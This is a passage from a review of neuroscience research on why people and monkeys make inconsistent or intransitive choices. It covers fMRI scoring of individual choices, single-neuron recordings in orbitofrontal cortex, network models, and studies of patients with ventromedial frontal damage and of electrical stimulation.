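### Scoring a single choice

Counting violations gives one number per person, which cannot be matched to brain activity that changes from trial to trial. Kurtz-David and colleagues therefore developed a score for each choice based on how much of the budget it wasted.

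Suppose someone ranks bundles by multiplying the two amounts, which is one of the many utility functions they allowed for. On a line where the two amounts add up to 60 tokens, the best bundle is 30 and 30, with a product of 900. The person picks 20 and 40, with a product of 800. An equally good bundle, with about 28.3 tokens in each account, would have needed a budget of only 56.6 tokens, so the choice wasted 5.7% of the budget.

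For each of many utility functions, a computer calculates this waste for every choice and combines the results into an overall score. The function with the lowest score best describes the person's preferences. The computer then repeats the calculation with one choice left out. The drop in the lowest score is that choice's contribution to the person's inconsistency.

The same utility function also gives a subjective value for each chosen bundle. Kurtz-David and colleagues included this value and the inconsistency of the choice in one analysis, along with response time, the slope of the line and the size of the budget. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain's inner surface, rose with both value and inconsistency. The areas where activity followed value and those where it followed inconsistency overlapped in 1,456 voxels,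 or 29% of the value area. In a more sensitive analysis of areas chosen beforehand, both signals appeared in vmPFC, anterior cingulate and posterior cingulate, but neither appeared in the ventral striatum.

Value explained less than 5% of the variation in inconsistency, so the overlap did not come from the two regressors measuring the same thing. The overlap also appeared within individual brains. In 24 of the 33 people, at least one of the three areas contained a patch whose activity followed both value and inconsistency, though Kurtz-David and colleagues found these patches only by using a very lenient threshold.

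### Why a noisy value signal might be stronger on bad choices

Kurtz-David and colleagues use noise in the value signal to explain why an area that computes value is more active when people choose badly. A worse option can win only when its signal happens to be higher than the better option's, so bad choices tend to occur when the signal is high.

Suppose option A is worth 4 and option B is worth 2, and the brain picks whichever has the higher reading, where a reading is the option's value plus noise. The noise could be skewed, with occasional large bursts, as neural activity often is, so that it adds 5 to a reading one time in ten and otherwise adds nothing. Or it could be symmetrical, equally likely to be −3, 0 or +3.

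| Noise | Winner | Average reading of the winner | Part due to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed | A | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Skewed | B | 7 | 5 |
| Symmetrical | A | 5 | 1 |
| Symmetrical | B | 4 | 2 |

Kurtz-David and colleagues assume skewed noise, which makes the winning option's value signal much higher when the worse option wins than when the better one does. With symmetrical noise, the signal is lower when the worse option wins, so the prediction about the total signal depends on the skew. But their regression already accounted for the average value of the chosen bundle, so the inconsistency score could pick up only what was left. The part of the signal due to noise is larger when the worse option wins, whether the noise is skewed or symmetrical, so their result fits a noisy value signal with either kind of noise.

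The model also shows how the two imaging studies disagree. Suppose someone chooses one gamble 19 times out of 20 and the other once. Kalenscher and colleagues assumed that the brain still registered a low value for the other gamble that one time, and that the person made an error in acting on that value. They recognised that the person might briefly have preferred the other gamble, but thought this unlikely. According to Kurtz-David and colleagues, the value of the usually rejected gamble was higher at that moment.

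Kalenscher and colleagues' own vmPFC data fit the noisy-value model rather well. Activity there was higher when people chose the gamble they usually rejected from that pair. Kalenscher and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that vmPFC might have been tracking the value of the gamble people had not chosen. Both studies could also have measured something that accompanies awkward choices, such as doubt.

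### What the overlap leaves open

An area can be active during inconsistent choices without causing them. The activity may instead reflect people noticing that a choice is difficult or feeling uneasy about it, and the BOLD signal is too slow to show whether the activity came before or after the decision. Kurtz-David and colleagues checked whether difficulty or confidence explained their result, and the overlap remained. However, they inferred confidence from how good or bad the chosen bundle was for each person, without asking people directly.

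Their score also depends on how well the set of utility functions fits a person's choices, so someone who consistently followed a peculiar rule would seem to waste money if no function in the set matched it. When Kurtz-David and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different set of functions, activity in the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate areas still correlated with the score. But when they scored each choice by the number of GARP violations it caused, which needs no assumption about the utility function, they found no brain area whose activity correlated with inconsistency. That score was zero for 73% of choices, so it may have varied too little to show a correlation. People who were more inconsistent overall also did not have higher average activity in the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate areas.

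The score also doesn't identify the cause of a lapse. Glimcher expects random inconsistency to be spread evenly over the whole range of values and structured inconsistency to appear in particular parts of it. Kalenscher's volunteers showed structured inconsistency, since their choices reversed as the gambles grew further apart. In the budget experiment, a person who compared the accounts attribute by attribute with curved weights, or who switched rules on steep lines, could have scored high without any noise.

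Asking the same question twice, as Birnbaum did, can help separate random noise from a fixed rule, because a fixed rule gives the same answer both times. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* used this method with games in which people chose between a familiar option and a less familiar one. People often answered differently the second time, but the pattern suggested a mixture of random noise and some hidden rule. Kurtz-David and colleagues drew their budget lines at random, so they could not make this comparison.

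People may also change their answers for reasons other than noise in the value signal. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) suggest that people build their preferences from memories, so a choice could change if they fail to recall something relevant or if their attention shifts. The values themselves may also drift, as those for snacks seemed to. Some people may even vary their choices on purpose. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli offered people the same gambles several times, sometimes in a row. People still switched between gambles, and Adamo and Coricelli used their mouse movements to link the switching to a deliberate strategy.

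Kurtz-David and colleagues accept that shifts in attention and changes of rule could be among the sources of variability. The supplementary notes to *The Neural Computation of Inconsistent Choice Behavior* report that eight of the 33 people seemed to change how they chose between the four parts of the experiment. The overlap remained when the score for each choice was based only on the part it belonged to, so those slow changes don't explain it, though changes from one trial to the next still could.

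### Slips of the hand

Inconsistency could also arise after the brain has settled on an option. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes noise in perceiving the options, noise in the computation and noise in the response. It describes an experiment in which people combined several cues to work out the right answer, and noise in the computation accounted for almost all their departures from ideal performance. The review cautions that systematic errors in the calculation could look like noise.

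Responding was harder in the budget experiment because people had to steer a pointer to an exact spot with a trackball. To test whether clumsiness contributed to inconsistency, Kurtz-David and colleagues asked them to move the pointer to a marked circle and, in another task, to a point given as a pair of numbers. People who missed by more were not significantly more inconsistent (the correlations were 0.14 for the circle and 0.11 for the numbers), but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship.

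A small slip of the hand has little effect on the score they used. Someone who aims for 30 and 30 but lands on 33 and 27 wastes only 0.5% of the budget, compared with 5.7% for landing on 20 and 40. Still, in the team's follow-up, *The Trembling Hand Unraveled*, Kurtz-David, Madar, Hakim and Levy concluded that the dynamics of the hand's movement do affect inconsistency. "Trembling hand" is a game theory term for a player accidentally making a different move from the one they chose.

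If part of the inconsistency arises in movement, that part comes from the readout of the value signal, and the signal itself may be less noisy than the 2019 study implied. This would not be evidence for attribute-wise comparison, because slips of the hand are as compatible with a single value per option as noisy values are. But it would make a person's inconsistency a less reliable measure of the noise in vmPFC.

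*Pre-acquired functional connectivity predicts choice inconsistency* (Madar, Kurtz-David and colleagues, 2024) also linked value and motor areas to inconsistent choices. The team scanned 40 people at rest, before they did a risky choice task, and measured *functional connectivity*, the extent to which activity in different areas rises and falls together. Models trained on these scans predicted how inconsistent each person would be, whether the models used only value and motor areas or the whole brain. The whole-brain models relied mostly on connections between value and motor areas.

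The result suggests that some people are more prone to inconsistency than others, and that resting brain scans can detect this tendency before they see any options. It can't explain why a person contradicts themselves on one trial and not on the next. The resting connections might reflect noisier values, less steady hands or a habit of switching rules. Madar and colleagues used a neural network trained on the resting scans of 37,000 people, which made its estimate of normal connectivity much more reliable. But they then had to tune it on their own volunteers, so the evidence for a link between connectivity and inconsistency still comes from 40 people.

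## Recordings from single neurons in monkeys

Electrode recordings, unlike functional MRI, can show whether the same neurons respond to different kinds of goods. In the early 2000s Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, working in John Assad's laboratory at Harvard Medical School, recorded from neurons in OFC while macaques chose between juices. He and Assad published the results in 2006, and most later work on value in single neurons builds on or challenges that experiment.

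### Pricing one juice in units of another

The monkey looked at a point in the centre of a screen while two offers appeared, one on each side. A second or two later, after a signal, it chose an offer by looking at it and received that juice. The amounts and the side on which each juice appeared changed from trial to trial.

A monkey offered equal amounts of two juices usually took its favourite, but it would switch if offered enough of the other. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that takes one unit of grape juice over three units of apple juice about half the time. The offer at which the monkey splits its choices evenly is called the *indifference point*, and the ratio at that point, here three units of apple to one of grape, is the *relative value* of the two juices.

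Researchers rarely hit the indifference point exactly, so they fit an S-shaped curve to the choice rates and find where it crosses 50%. *Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa Schioppa, 2010) describes a session in which a monkey was indifferent between 4.1 units of weak Kool-Aid and one unit of water. The ratio varies with the monkey, the juices and the day. Applying it to larger amounts assumes that two units of a juice are worth twice as much as one.

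Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared many quantities that OFC neurons might signal, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. Three other quantities explained the activity best. *Offer value* cells followed the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chose it. *Chosen value* cells followed the value of the juice the monkey chose. *Chosen juice* cells signaled only which juice it chose. The table shows what each type of cell would signal if one unit of grape juice were worth three of apple, with values in units of apple juice.

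| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 1 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 6 | 6 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 1 | 6 | Grape |

The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common currency. They fire at the same rate for two units of grape juice as for six of apple, although the apple drink is three times as large. Padoa-Schioppa also estimated the relative value of two juices from one such cell, by dividing the extra spikes per unit of juice A by the extra spikes per unit of juice B. The ratio was 3.0 ± 1.4, compared with 3.2 from the monkey's choices. A cell that responded only to volume would have a ratio of 1.

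But a chosen value cell may reflect a decision the monkey has already made. Offer value cells are better candidates for the input to the decision, though the evidence from them is more ambiguous. Within a session, the value of an apple juice offer depends only on the amount of juice, so a cell that tracked amount alone would look the same as one that tracked value. The two accounts also predict the same responses. If each juice counts as an attribute, one offer has some grape and no apple, and the other has some apple and no grape. Comparing them on apple therefore gives the value of the apple offer.

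Experiments that vary more than the amount of reward help with the first problem. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews several. Some OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to more juice and to a longer wait for it. Others reflected the trade-off between the amount of juice and the effort of getting it. Male macaques also gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity followed the value implied by that trade. In rodents, however, different groups of OFC cells responded to the amount of food and to the delay.

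### The same response whatever the alternative

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, asked whether OFC neurons encode a juice's value differently depending on the other juice on offer. They recorded from 557 neurons over 124 sessions while offering monkeys three juices in pairs (A with B, B with C, and C with A). A neuron that followed the value of B responded the same way whether the alternative was A or C, a property they called *menu invariance*.

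The monkeys generally preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C. Padoa-Schioppa also describes a stricter form of consistency, in which the relative values multiply. If one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth six of C.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance in OFC may explain why people and animals usually choose transitively. They reason that a chooser who always takes the higher-valued option can choose in a cycle, and so violate transitivity, only if some option's value changes with the alternative.

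The logic is sound, but the converse does not hold, because values can change with the alternative and still give transitive choices, as they do when the brain divides both values by a shared total. Menu invariance also rules out cycles only if the monkey decides by comparing these values, and noise in them could still produce an occasional cycle. More importantly, these monkeys showed no regular cycles, so the experiment cannot show what OFC neurons do when a chooser behaves like Tversky's students. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest looking for the conditions under which menu invariance fails.

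### Adjusting to the range of offers

OFC neurons do change their responses over a longer period. They fire roughly in proportion to value, but the slope depends on the range of values on offer. If a juice comes in amounts from 0 to 5, a neuron might reach its highest rate at 5. If the range widens to 10, it reaches that rate at 10, so each unit adds half as many spikes. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, the neurons adjust partly from one trial to the next but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adjust fully. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa later found that the adjustment is incomplete (*Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, 2019).

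This *range adaptation* could distort choices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of juice A in amounts from 0 to 2 and juice B in amounts from 0 to 5. One unit of A is half its maximum and produces the same firing as 2.5 units of B. If the range of B doubles, one unit of A matches five units of B. A monkey that compared raw firing rates would then demand twice as much B for one unit of A, merely because it had been seeing larger offers of B.

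Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If the brain compared raw firing rates, the relative value of the two juices should have changed by a factor of two. Instead, the ratio of the relative values in the two halves of the session averaged 1.006. Some later step must therefore correct for the range, and they propose that the connections from offer value cells to the next group of neurons grow stronger or weaker to compensate.

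Range adaptation therefore need not make choices intransitive. Each neuron adapts to the range of its own juice over many trials, not to the other juice offered on the current trial, so an offer has the same value in every pair as long as the ranges stay the same. Even without the correction, these values would put all the offers in one order. Choices could become inconsistent if the ranges changed and the correction lagged behind. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that such a lag might explain some human biases, such as *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay.

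Rustichini and colleagues argue that adaptation makes choices more accurate, even if a later step cancels it. Neurons are noisy, and spreading a narrow range of values over their full range of firing makes similar offers easier to tell apart. The monkeys lost about 5% of the value at stake, on a scale where always choosing the better offer loses 0% and choosing at random loses 100%. In simulations, the loss rose to 15% with choice curves half as steep and to 55% with curves a tenth as steep. The monkeys' choices also tended to be noisier in sessions with a wider range of values, so the range can affect how consistently an animal chooses without changing what it prefers.

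### Sweetness and probability on separate bars

A juice offer has no parts that a monkey can look at separately. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed each drink as two bars, one for sweetness and one for probability. Perkins and colleagues had found signs of attribute-wise comparison in an earlier study with this display. At least two years after that study, Perkins and Rich tested the same two macaques, tracking their gaze and recording from 322 OFC neurons. The recording sites overlapped with the part of OFC that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had studied.

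A neuron that signals the total value of the chosen drink should respond in the same direction to the drink's sweetness and its probability. Only about 10% of neurons did so at any one time. Almost none responded to both attributes of the rejected drink, although comparing total values would also require the rejected drink's total. Between 20% and 30% responded to a single attribute, most often one of the chosen drink's.

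The timing of the signals was also evidence against a comparison of totals. Early in the trial, up to 20% of neurons were best described as following the better or worse of the two sweetness levels, or of the two probabilities, regardless of which drink it belonged to. About half a second later, more neurons followed the attributes of the chosen or rejected drink. The few neurons that combined both attributes of the chosen drink also did so late, so Perkins and Rich think they signal the expected result of the decision rather than an input to it.

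These results did not show that the neurons compared anything. A neuron that subtracts one option's sweetness from another's should fire more as the first option gets sweeter and less as the second does. Perkins and Rich found this pattern only when they took into account where the monkey was looking.

### How the test for subtraction works

For each neuron, Perkins and Rich measured the firing rate in short windows around the moment when the monkey's gaze landed on a bar. They first removed whatever the attributes of the chosen and rejected drinks could explain. They then fitted this equation to the remaining activity, with each attribute scored from 1 to 5 and centred on zero:

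remaining firing = b₀ + b₁ × bar looked at + b₂ × other bar of the same drink + b₃ × matching bar of the other drink + b₄ × last bar + controls

The controls included which attribute the monkey was looking at, where the bar was on the screen, and whether a taller bar was better or worse. Each b measures how much the firing changes when its bar improves by one level and the others stay the same. The signs of the b values should differ between kinds of neuron.

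| What the neuron signals | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the attribute looked at | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of the drink looked at | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| One drink's total minus the other's | + | + | − | − |
| One attribute minus the matching attribute | + | 0 | − | 0 |

Some neurons fire less as things get better, which reverses the sign of all their coefficients, so Perkins and Rich also compared b₁ with b₃ across neurons. If the neurons subtract, those with a strongly positive b₁ should have a strongly negative b₃, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.47 when the monkeys looked at sweetness and −0.86 when they looked at probability. Perkins and Rich found no relationship between b₁ and b₂, which should have been positively correlated if the neurons were adding up the value of the drink.

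Suppose a neuron has a b₁ of 2 and a b₃ of −2. When the monkey looks at a drink with a sweetness of 4 while the other drink has a sweetness of 1, the neuron fires 2 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 6 spikes per second above its baseline. When the monkey looks at the weaker drink, the neuron fires 6 spikes per second below its baseline. The average across all the neurons showed a similar reversal about 200 milliseconds after the monkeys moved their eyes.

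Monkeys tend to look first at good bars and at the drink they will choose, so neurons could appear to depend on gaze when they don't. When Perkins and Rich shuffled the labels for which bar the monkey was looking at, the gaze effect disappeared. They also simulated neurons that did not depend on gaze, and fewer than 1.5% of these were classified as gaze-dependent.

The subtraction signal is still modest, since no more than about 10% of neurons significantly followed any one bar in relation to gaze at any moment. There was also a weaker negative relationship between the bar a monkey looked at and the *unlike* bar of the other drink, which a pure comparison of matching attributes would not produce. The first step of the analysis may have removed some signs of a combined value, because a monkey tends to look at the drink it will choose.

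### Comparison without cycles

Hayden argues in his commentary that a neuron whose firing reflects the difference between two sweetness levels has already compared them. Turning that difference into a choice would take one more step. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so if a neuron stops firing when the difference is unfavourable to one option, any firing indicates that this option has won. He speculates that the brain might work this way because it is hard to get the right information to the right neuron at the right time, and adding up an option's full value requires more information to be delivered like this.

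That extra step would determine which drink is sweeter, but not which to choose when one is sweeter and the other is more likely to arrive. The brain probably does not combine the results in most of these OFC neurons before the choice, and the recordings do not show where it combines them.

The monkeys' choices suggest that comparing attributes need not lead to choosing in cycles. Perkins and Rich compared a model that adds weighted sweetness to weighted probability with one that multiplies them, as the usual formula for expected value does. The additive model fitted better in nearly every session. With linear weights, subtracting attribute by attribute gives the same choices as comparing totals, so a monkey that chooses this way would produce cycles only through noise.

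The multiplying model would not have produced cycles either, because it also gives each drink a single value. Perkins and Rich did not test any model in which the weight of a difference changes with its size. The adding model fit better than the multiplying model, but this does not show that the monkeys' weights stayed the same whatever the size of the difference. The regression on firing rates also assumes linear relationships.

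The shape matters because Perkins and Rich suggest that the subtraction might come from divisive normalization. If the brain divides the difference between two options' scores on each attribute by the sum of those scores, two attributes with unequal weights are enough to produce a cycle. Both monkeys gave probability slightly more weight than sweetness. To make the effect easy to see, suppose the second attribute counts double, and option A scores 9 and 10, B scores 3 and 16, and C scores 1 and 25. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

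| Pair | First attribute | Second attribute, doubled | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 6/12 = 0.50 for A | 2 × 6/26 = 0.46 for B | A |
| B or C | 2/4 = 0.50 for B | 2 × 9/41 = 0.44 for C | B |
| A or C | 8/10 = 0.80 for A | 2 × 15/35 = 0.86 for C | C |

A monkey whose neurons worked like this could make cyclic choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but only with certain options. A neuron that subtracts and one that subtracts and then divides might also look similar in a recording.

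### Whether the recordings conflict

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose firing does not depend on the alternative, while Perkins and Rich found neurons that subtract it. These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the juice task, the monkeys kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while the offers were in view, so the analysis could not have revealed a signal that depends on looking at one offer and then the other. When Perkins and Rich ignored gaze, they found no subtraction either. Two juices also share few attributes besides amount, and Perkins and Rich accept that choices between options without shared attributes may need a combined value.

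A third experiment falls between the two. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys bundles of two juices, with the amount of each juice marked in its own rectangle (*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*). In one test, a monkey gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.3 ml of grape juice. Some OFC neurons responded equally to different bundles that the monkey liked equally, and more strongly to a bundle it preferred, even when that bundle contained less of one juice. Other neurons followed only one juice, but as a group they also reflected the monkey's preferences.

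Those combined signals are hard to reconcile with the idea that OFC only compares attributes. The monkeys could see the two parts of each bundle separately, so separate display does not by itself prevent neurons from combining them. But in many trials the alternative was an empty bundle, so there was nothing to compare. One neuron, tested with two nonempty bundles, responded to the chosen bundle the same way as when the alternative was empty. That fits both menu invariance and Perkins and Rich's view that such neurons signal what the monkey expects to receive.

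The order in which a monkey receives information may matter more than the kind of option. Perkins and Rich describe an experiment by Hunt and colleagues in which monkeys saw the attributes of two options one at a time. When the first two items shown were the same attribute of different options, OFC neurons responded to them in opposite directions, as in a comparison. When both belonged to the same option, the neurons responded in the same direction, as if adding up its value. Similarly, Tversky expected voters to evaluate each candidate as a whole after hearing whole speeches, but to compare candidates issue by issue when they heard about one issue at a time.

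Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many OFC neurons tracked the difference in value when the second appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*). Perkins and Rich point out that the options varied on two attributes, so the neurons may have been tracking the difference in just one attribute, which rises and falls with total value. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a 2022 study, found that weak electrical stimulation of OFC disrupted the comparison but not the values of the offers. This result links OFC to comparison but doesn't settle whether it compares total values or single attributes.

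The most direct test would be to record the same neurons while a monkey chose between plain juices in one task and between drinks with separate bars in another, free to move its eyes in both.

### A network that builds value

*Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) proposes that OFC is a network that turns an option's attributes into a value, rather than a store of values or a place for comparing them. An input layer of neurons responds to the option's features, and an integration layer combines them. Neurons elsewhere can then read out the value as a weighted sum of the network's activity. Such a network would include both neurons that respond to one attribute and neurons that respond to a combination.

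The model also explains a mismatch between human scans and monkey recordings. In human scans, activity in this part of the brain usually rises with value, but in monkeys some neurons fire more for better options and others fire less. Pessiglione and Daunizeau ran simulations and kept those in which total activity had the same weak positive correlation with value as human recordings (0.05 to 0.1). In these, 49.8% to 65.6% of individual neurons correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8% in one set of monkey recordings.

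Being able to read a value from a group of neurons does not show that the brain computes that value. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* reports that software could predict the monkeys' choices between bundles with 80% accuracy from as few as ten neurons. But if some neurons track sweetness and others track probability, software can always recover a total by adding their activity with suitable weights, even if no neuron ever does. The same freedom to choose weights makes the network hard to refute with Perkins and Rich's data.

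The simplest version of the network handles one option at a time, so Pessiglione and Daunizeau added connections that let it hold the values of both the current option and the previous one during a choice. They adjusted the connections so that an option had the same value in either position, which made the choices perfectly transitive. They then removed neurons from the integration layer at random. An option's value now depended on whether the network considered it first or second, and cycles became more common. When more than 70% of the layer was gone, cycles were more frequent than the 25% that random values would produce. When the whole layer was gone, cycles disappeared because the network gave every option the same value.

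A bias toward the first option can produce cycles without any comparison of attributes. Suppose three options are equally good, and the damage adds a little value to whichever comes first. The chooser then takes A over B when A comes first, B over C when B comes first, and C over A when C comes first. Reversing the order of each pair would reverse the cycle, and Pessiglione and Daunizeau predict that people with this kind of damage will change their minds when the same two options come in the opposite order. By contrast, an employer who ignored small gaps in IQ would pick the same applicant in either order.

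## Brain damage, stimulation and inactivation

Pessiglione and Daunizeau made a simulated network choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) by removing some of its neurons. People may make similar choices after a stroke, a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery damages the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes vmPFC and OFC.

Scans and recordings can only show that activity rises and falls with value. Some neurons could register how good an offer is while others make the choice. To test whether neurons affect choices, researchers have to interfere with them and see whether choices change. Brain damage and temporary inactivation show whether a chooser can manage without an area, and electrical stimulation shows whether changing the activity there changes the choice.

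### Patients who contradict themselves

In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked people to make hypothetical choices between pairs of colours, foods and famous people. Patients with ventromedial damage broke transitivity more often than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe did. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, found a similar problem when people chose between real snacks in varying amounts. Patients with ventromedial damage violated GARP, the economists' test of consistency, more often than other people did.

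Poor eyesight, inattention or difficulty with the task could also make someone inconsistent. To check, Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, gave 15 patients with ventromedial damage two kinds of task with the same format. In some tasks they chose which of two fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes or puppies they preferred. In others they picked the older face, the longer line or the purer blue. Each task had 12 items and showed every pair once. The patients contradicted themselves more than healthy people did about what they preferred, but not significantly more about faces, lines and blues.

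Henri-Bhargava and colleagues counted contradictions by ranking the items by how often a person chose each one, then counting the choices that went against that ranking. Every such choice is part of at least one cycle. If someone chose a low-ranked puppy over a high-ranked one, they must also have chosen the high-ranked puppy over some third puppy, and that third puppy over the low-ranked one.

The patients took about as long to choose as healthy people did, and they chose faster when two items were far apart in their ranking. If the damage had made them impulsive, they should have been quicker overall, and if it had made everything seem equally good, the distance between items should have affected their speed less. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues thought the best explanation was that the patients still assigned values to the options, but these values changed from one choice to the next.

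The three studies are not fully independent. Of the 15 patients, three had taken part in the 2007 study and seven also took part in the snack study. The result held without those three. Because each pair appeared only once, the extra contradictions could have come from either noise or a fixed rule that produces cycles. For example, doubling the noise in the employer's totals for Ann, Bea and Cal would raise the rate of cycles from about 16% to 22%.

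### Fifteen answers to every question

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by testing 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar, and between gambles of equal expected value. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and each person saw every pair 15 times, usually over two days. The researchers also repeated the older method of counting contradictions, using a separate set of 10 or 11 items and showing each pair once.

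With the older method, patients with ventromedial damage again went against their own ranking more often than healthy people, in 9.9% of choices compared with 5.7%. This difference was only just significant, on a test that looked only for an increase. Patients with other frontal damage also contradicted themselves more than healthy people, in 9.1% of choices, which the earlier studies had not found. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may explain this, because other parts of the frontal lobe are involved in decisions about risk.

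The repeated choices allowed them to use the triangle inequality to test whether each person's choice rates fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. None of the 39 tests on patients with ventromedial damage (13 people in three categories) rejected the mixture. In 34 tests the rates satisfied the inequality, and in the other five they violated it by no more than chance could explain.

Yu and colleagues then fitted a *drift diffusion model*, a common model of evidence accumulation. In their version, evidence builds faster when the two items are further apart in the person's ranking. The estimated noise averaged 0.12 for the patients with ventromedial damage, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other patients. No other part of the model differed between the groups. When they chose the lower-ranked item, patients with ventromedial damage took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for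 healthy people. The model predicts these faster choices when noise pushes the evidence to the wrong threshold early.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the patients' preferences were transitive but less stable. The evidence for extra noise is fairly convincing, since it appeared in both the choices and their timing. The evidence for transitive underlying preferences is weaker, because noisier choices make the test easier to pass. Someone who tossed a coin every time would choose A over B, B over C and A over C half the time each, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below the limit of 1. One patient took the higher-ranked artwork between 53% and 73% of the time in every pair, and rates in that range can't exceed the limit, whatever process produced them. The less sensitive gambler described earlier used one cyclic rule throughout and still passed the test, so noise could hide such a rule in these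 patients too.

Passing the test also does not show that each patient had a single value for each option, because several transitive evaluators taking turns would pass it too. Breaking the weak rule would count against a single noisy value, and one patient's majority choices among three gambles formed a cycle. Out of 15 choices for each pair, the patient chose X over Y 10 times, Y over Z 10 times, and Z over X 8 times. But one different answer between X and Z would have removed the cycle, so chance could easily explain it.

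The drift diffusion model doesn't settle this either, because it assumes one ranking for each person and treats every departure from it as noise. Yu and colleagues suggest that the region might help people repeat the same ranking without working out any values. It might store memories of earlier choices, or recognise the situation and bring back the preferences that go with it. A patient who had lost that ability could switch between rankings even if each ranking was intact.

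Not every study finds that the damage makes people less consistent. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* notes that the effects are small when they appear, and that patients still make decisions readily. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the outcome. Healthy people's previous bets biased their next ones, and medial prefrontal damage reduced some of the biases in betting. If the region normally makes past choices influence the present one, damage to it could make choices less stable in one task and less biased in another.

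### Whole objects and their parts

*Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) also reviews experiments from Fellows's group on how patients combine the attributes of an option. When patients with ventromedial damage decided which politicians to vote for, they gave less weight than other people to how competent the candidates looked, but about the usual weight to how attractive they were. When they judged paintings, they gave less weight to emotion but used visual balance normally. Their judgments were still reliable, so the damage had changed how much some attributes counted and had not simply added noise.

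Competence and emotion may be harder to judge because they depend on combinations of features. A smile, for example, can mean different things in a wedding scene and in a battle scene. Fellows's group tested this idea with artificial objects, using 12 patients with ventromedial damage, 12 with other frontal damage and 24 healthy people. In one condition, people could work out an object's value by adding up the values of its attributes. In the other, the value depended on how two attributes were combined. These made-up values show the difference:

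| Object | Value when the parts add up | Value when the combination matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red, long tail | 50 | 50 |
| Red, short tail | 30 | 10 |
| Blue, long tail | 20 | 10 |
| Blue, short tail | 0 | 50 |

In the middle column, red is worth 30 and a long tail is worth 20. In the last column, red and blue objects both average 30, as do long-tailed and short-tailed ones, so neither colour nor tail length predicts value on its own. Someone who compared the objects on colour, then on tail length, and added up the results would choose perfectly in the first condition and no better than chance in the second.

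The patients with ventromedial damage chose normally when an option's value was the sum of its attributes' values, and poorly when it depended on how the attributes were combined. This is some of the clearest evidence that the region helps people value whole options. It also suggests that people can compare options attribute by attribute, or add up separate attribute values, without this region. But the patients may instead have had trouble recognising or remembering the combinations, which also involves the hippocampus and nearby areas. A task that asked people to name the combinations without valuing them could check this.

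### Changing values with electricity

Brain damage is permanent and rarely confined to one area, and patients may adapt to it over the years. Electrical stimulation can change activity in one small area on some trials but not others. In experiments published in 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed current through monkeys' OFC while the monkeys chose between two juices.

The experimenters could not excite only the neurons that followed one juice, because those cells are mixed in with cells that follow the other. Instead they relied on range adaptation, in which an OFC neuron spreads its firing over the range of values on offer. Suppose each juice's neurons fire between 0 and 10 spikes, and the current adds one spike to both groups. If the apple juice offers are worth between 0 and 4, one spike corresponds to 0.4 of value. If the grape juice offers are worth between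 0 and 10, one spike corresponds to 1. An apple offer worth 4 would normally beat a grape offer worth 3.6, but the current would raise their values to 4.4 and 4.6, so the monkey should choose the grape.

Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted, and the effect was strongest at 50 microamps. The team also ran pairs of sessions with the same two juices and the same electrode position, changing only the ranges, and the bias tended to change with them. Neither a general disturbance nor a monkey falling back on its favourite juice would explain that change. The result also fits Rustichini and colleagues' finding that a later step corrects for range. If the brain compared raw firing rates, an extra spike for each juice would cancel out.

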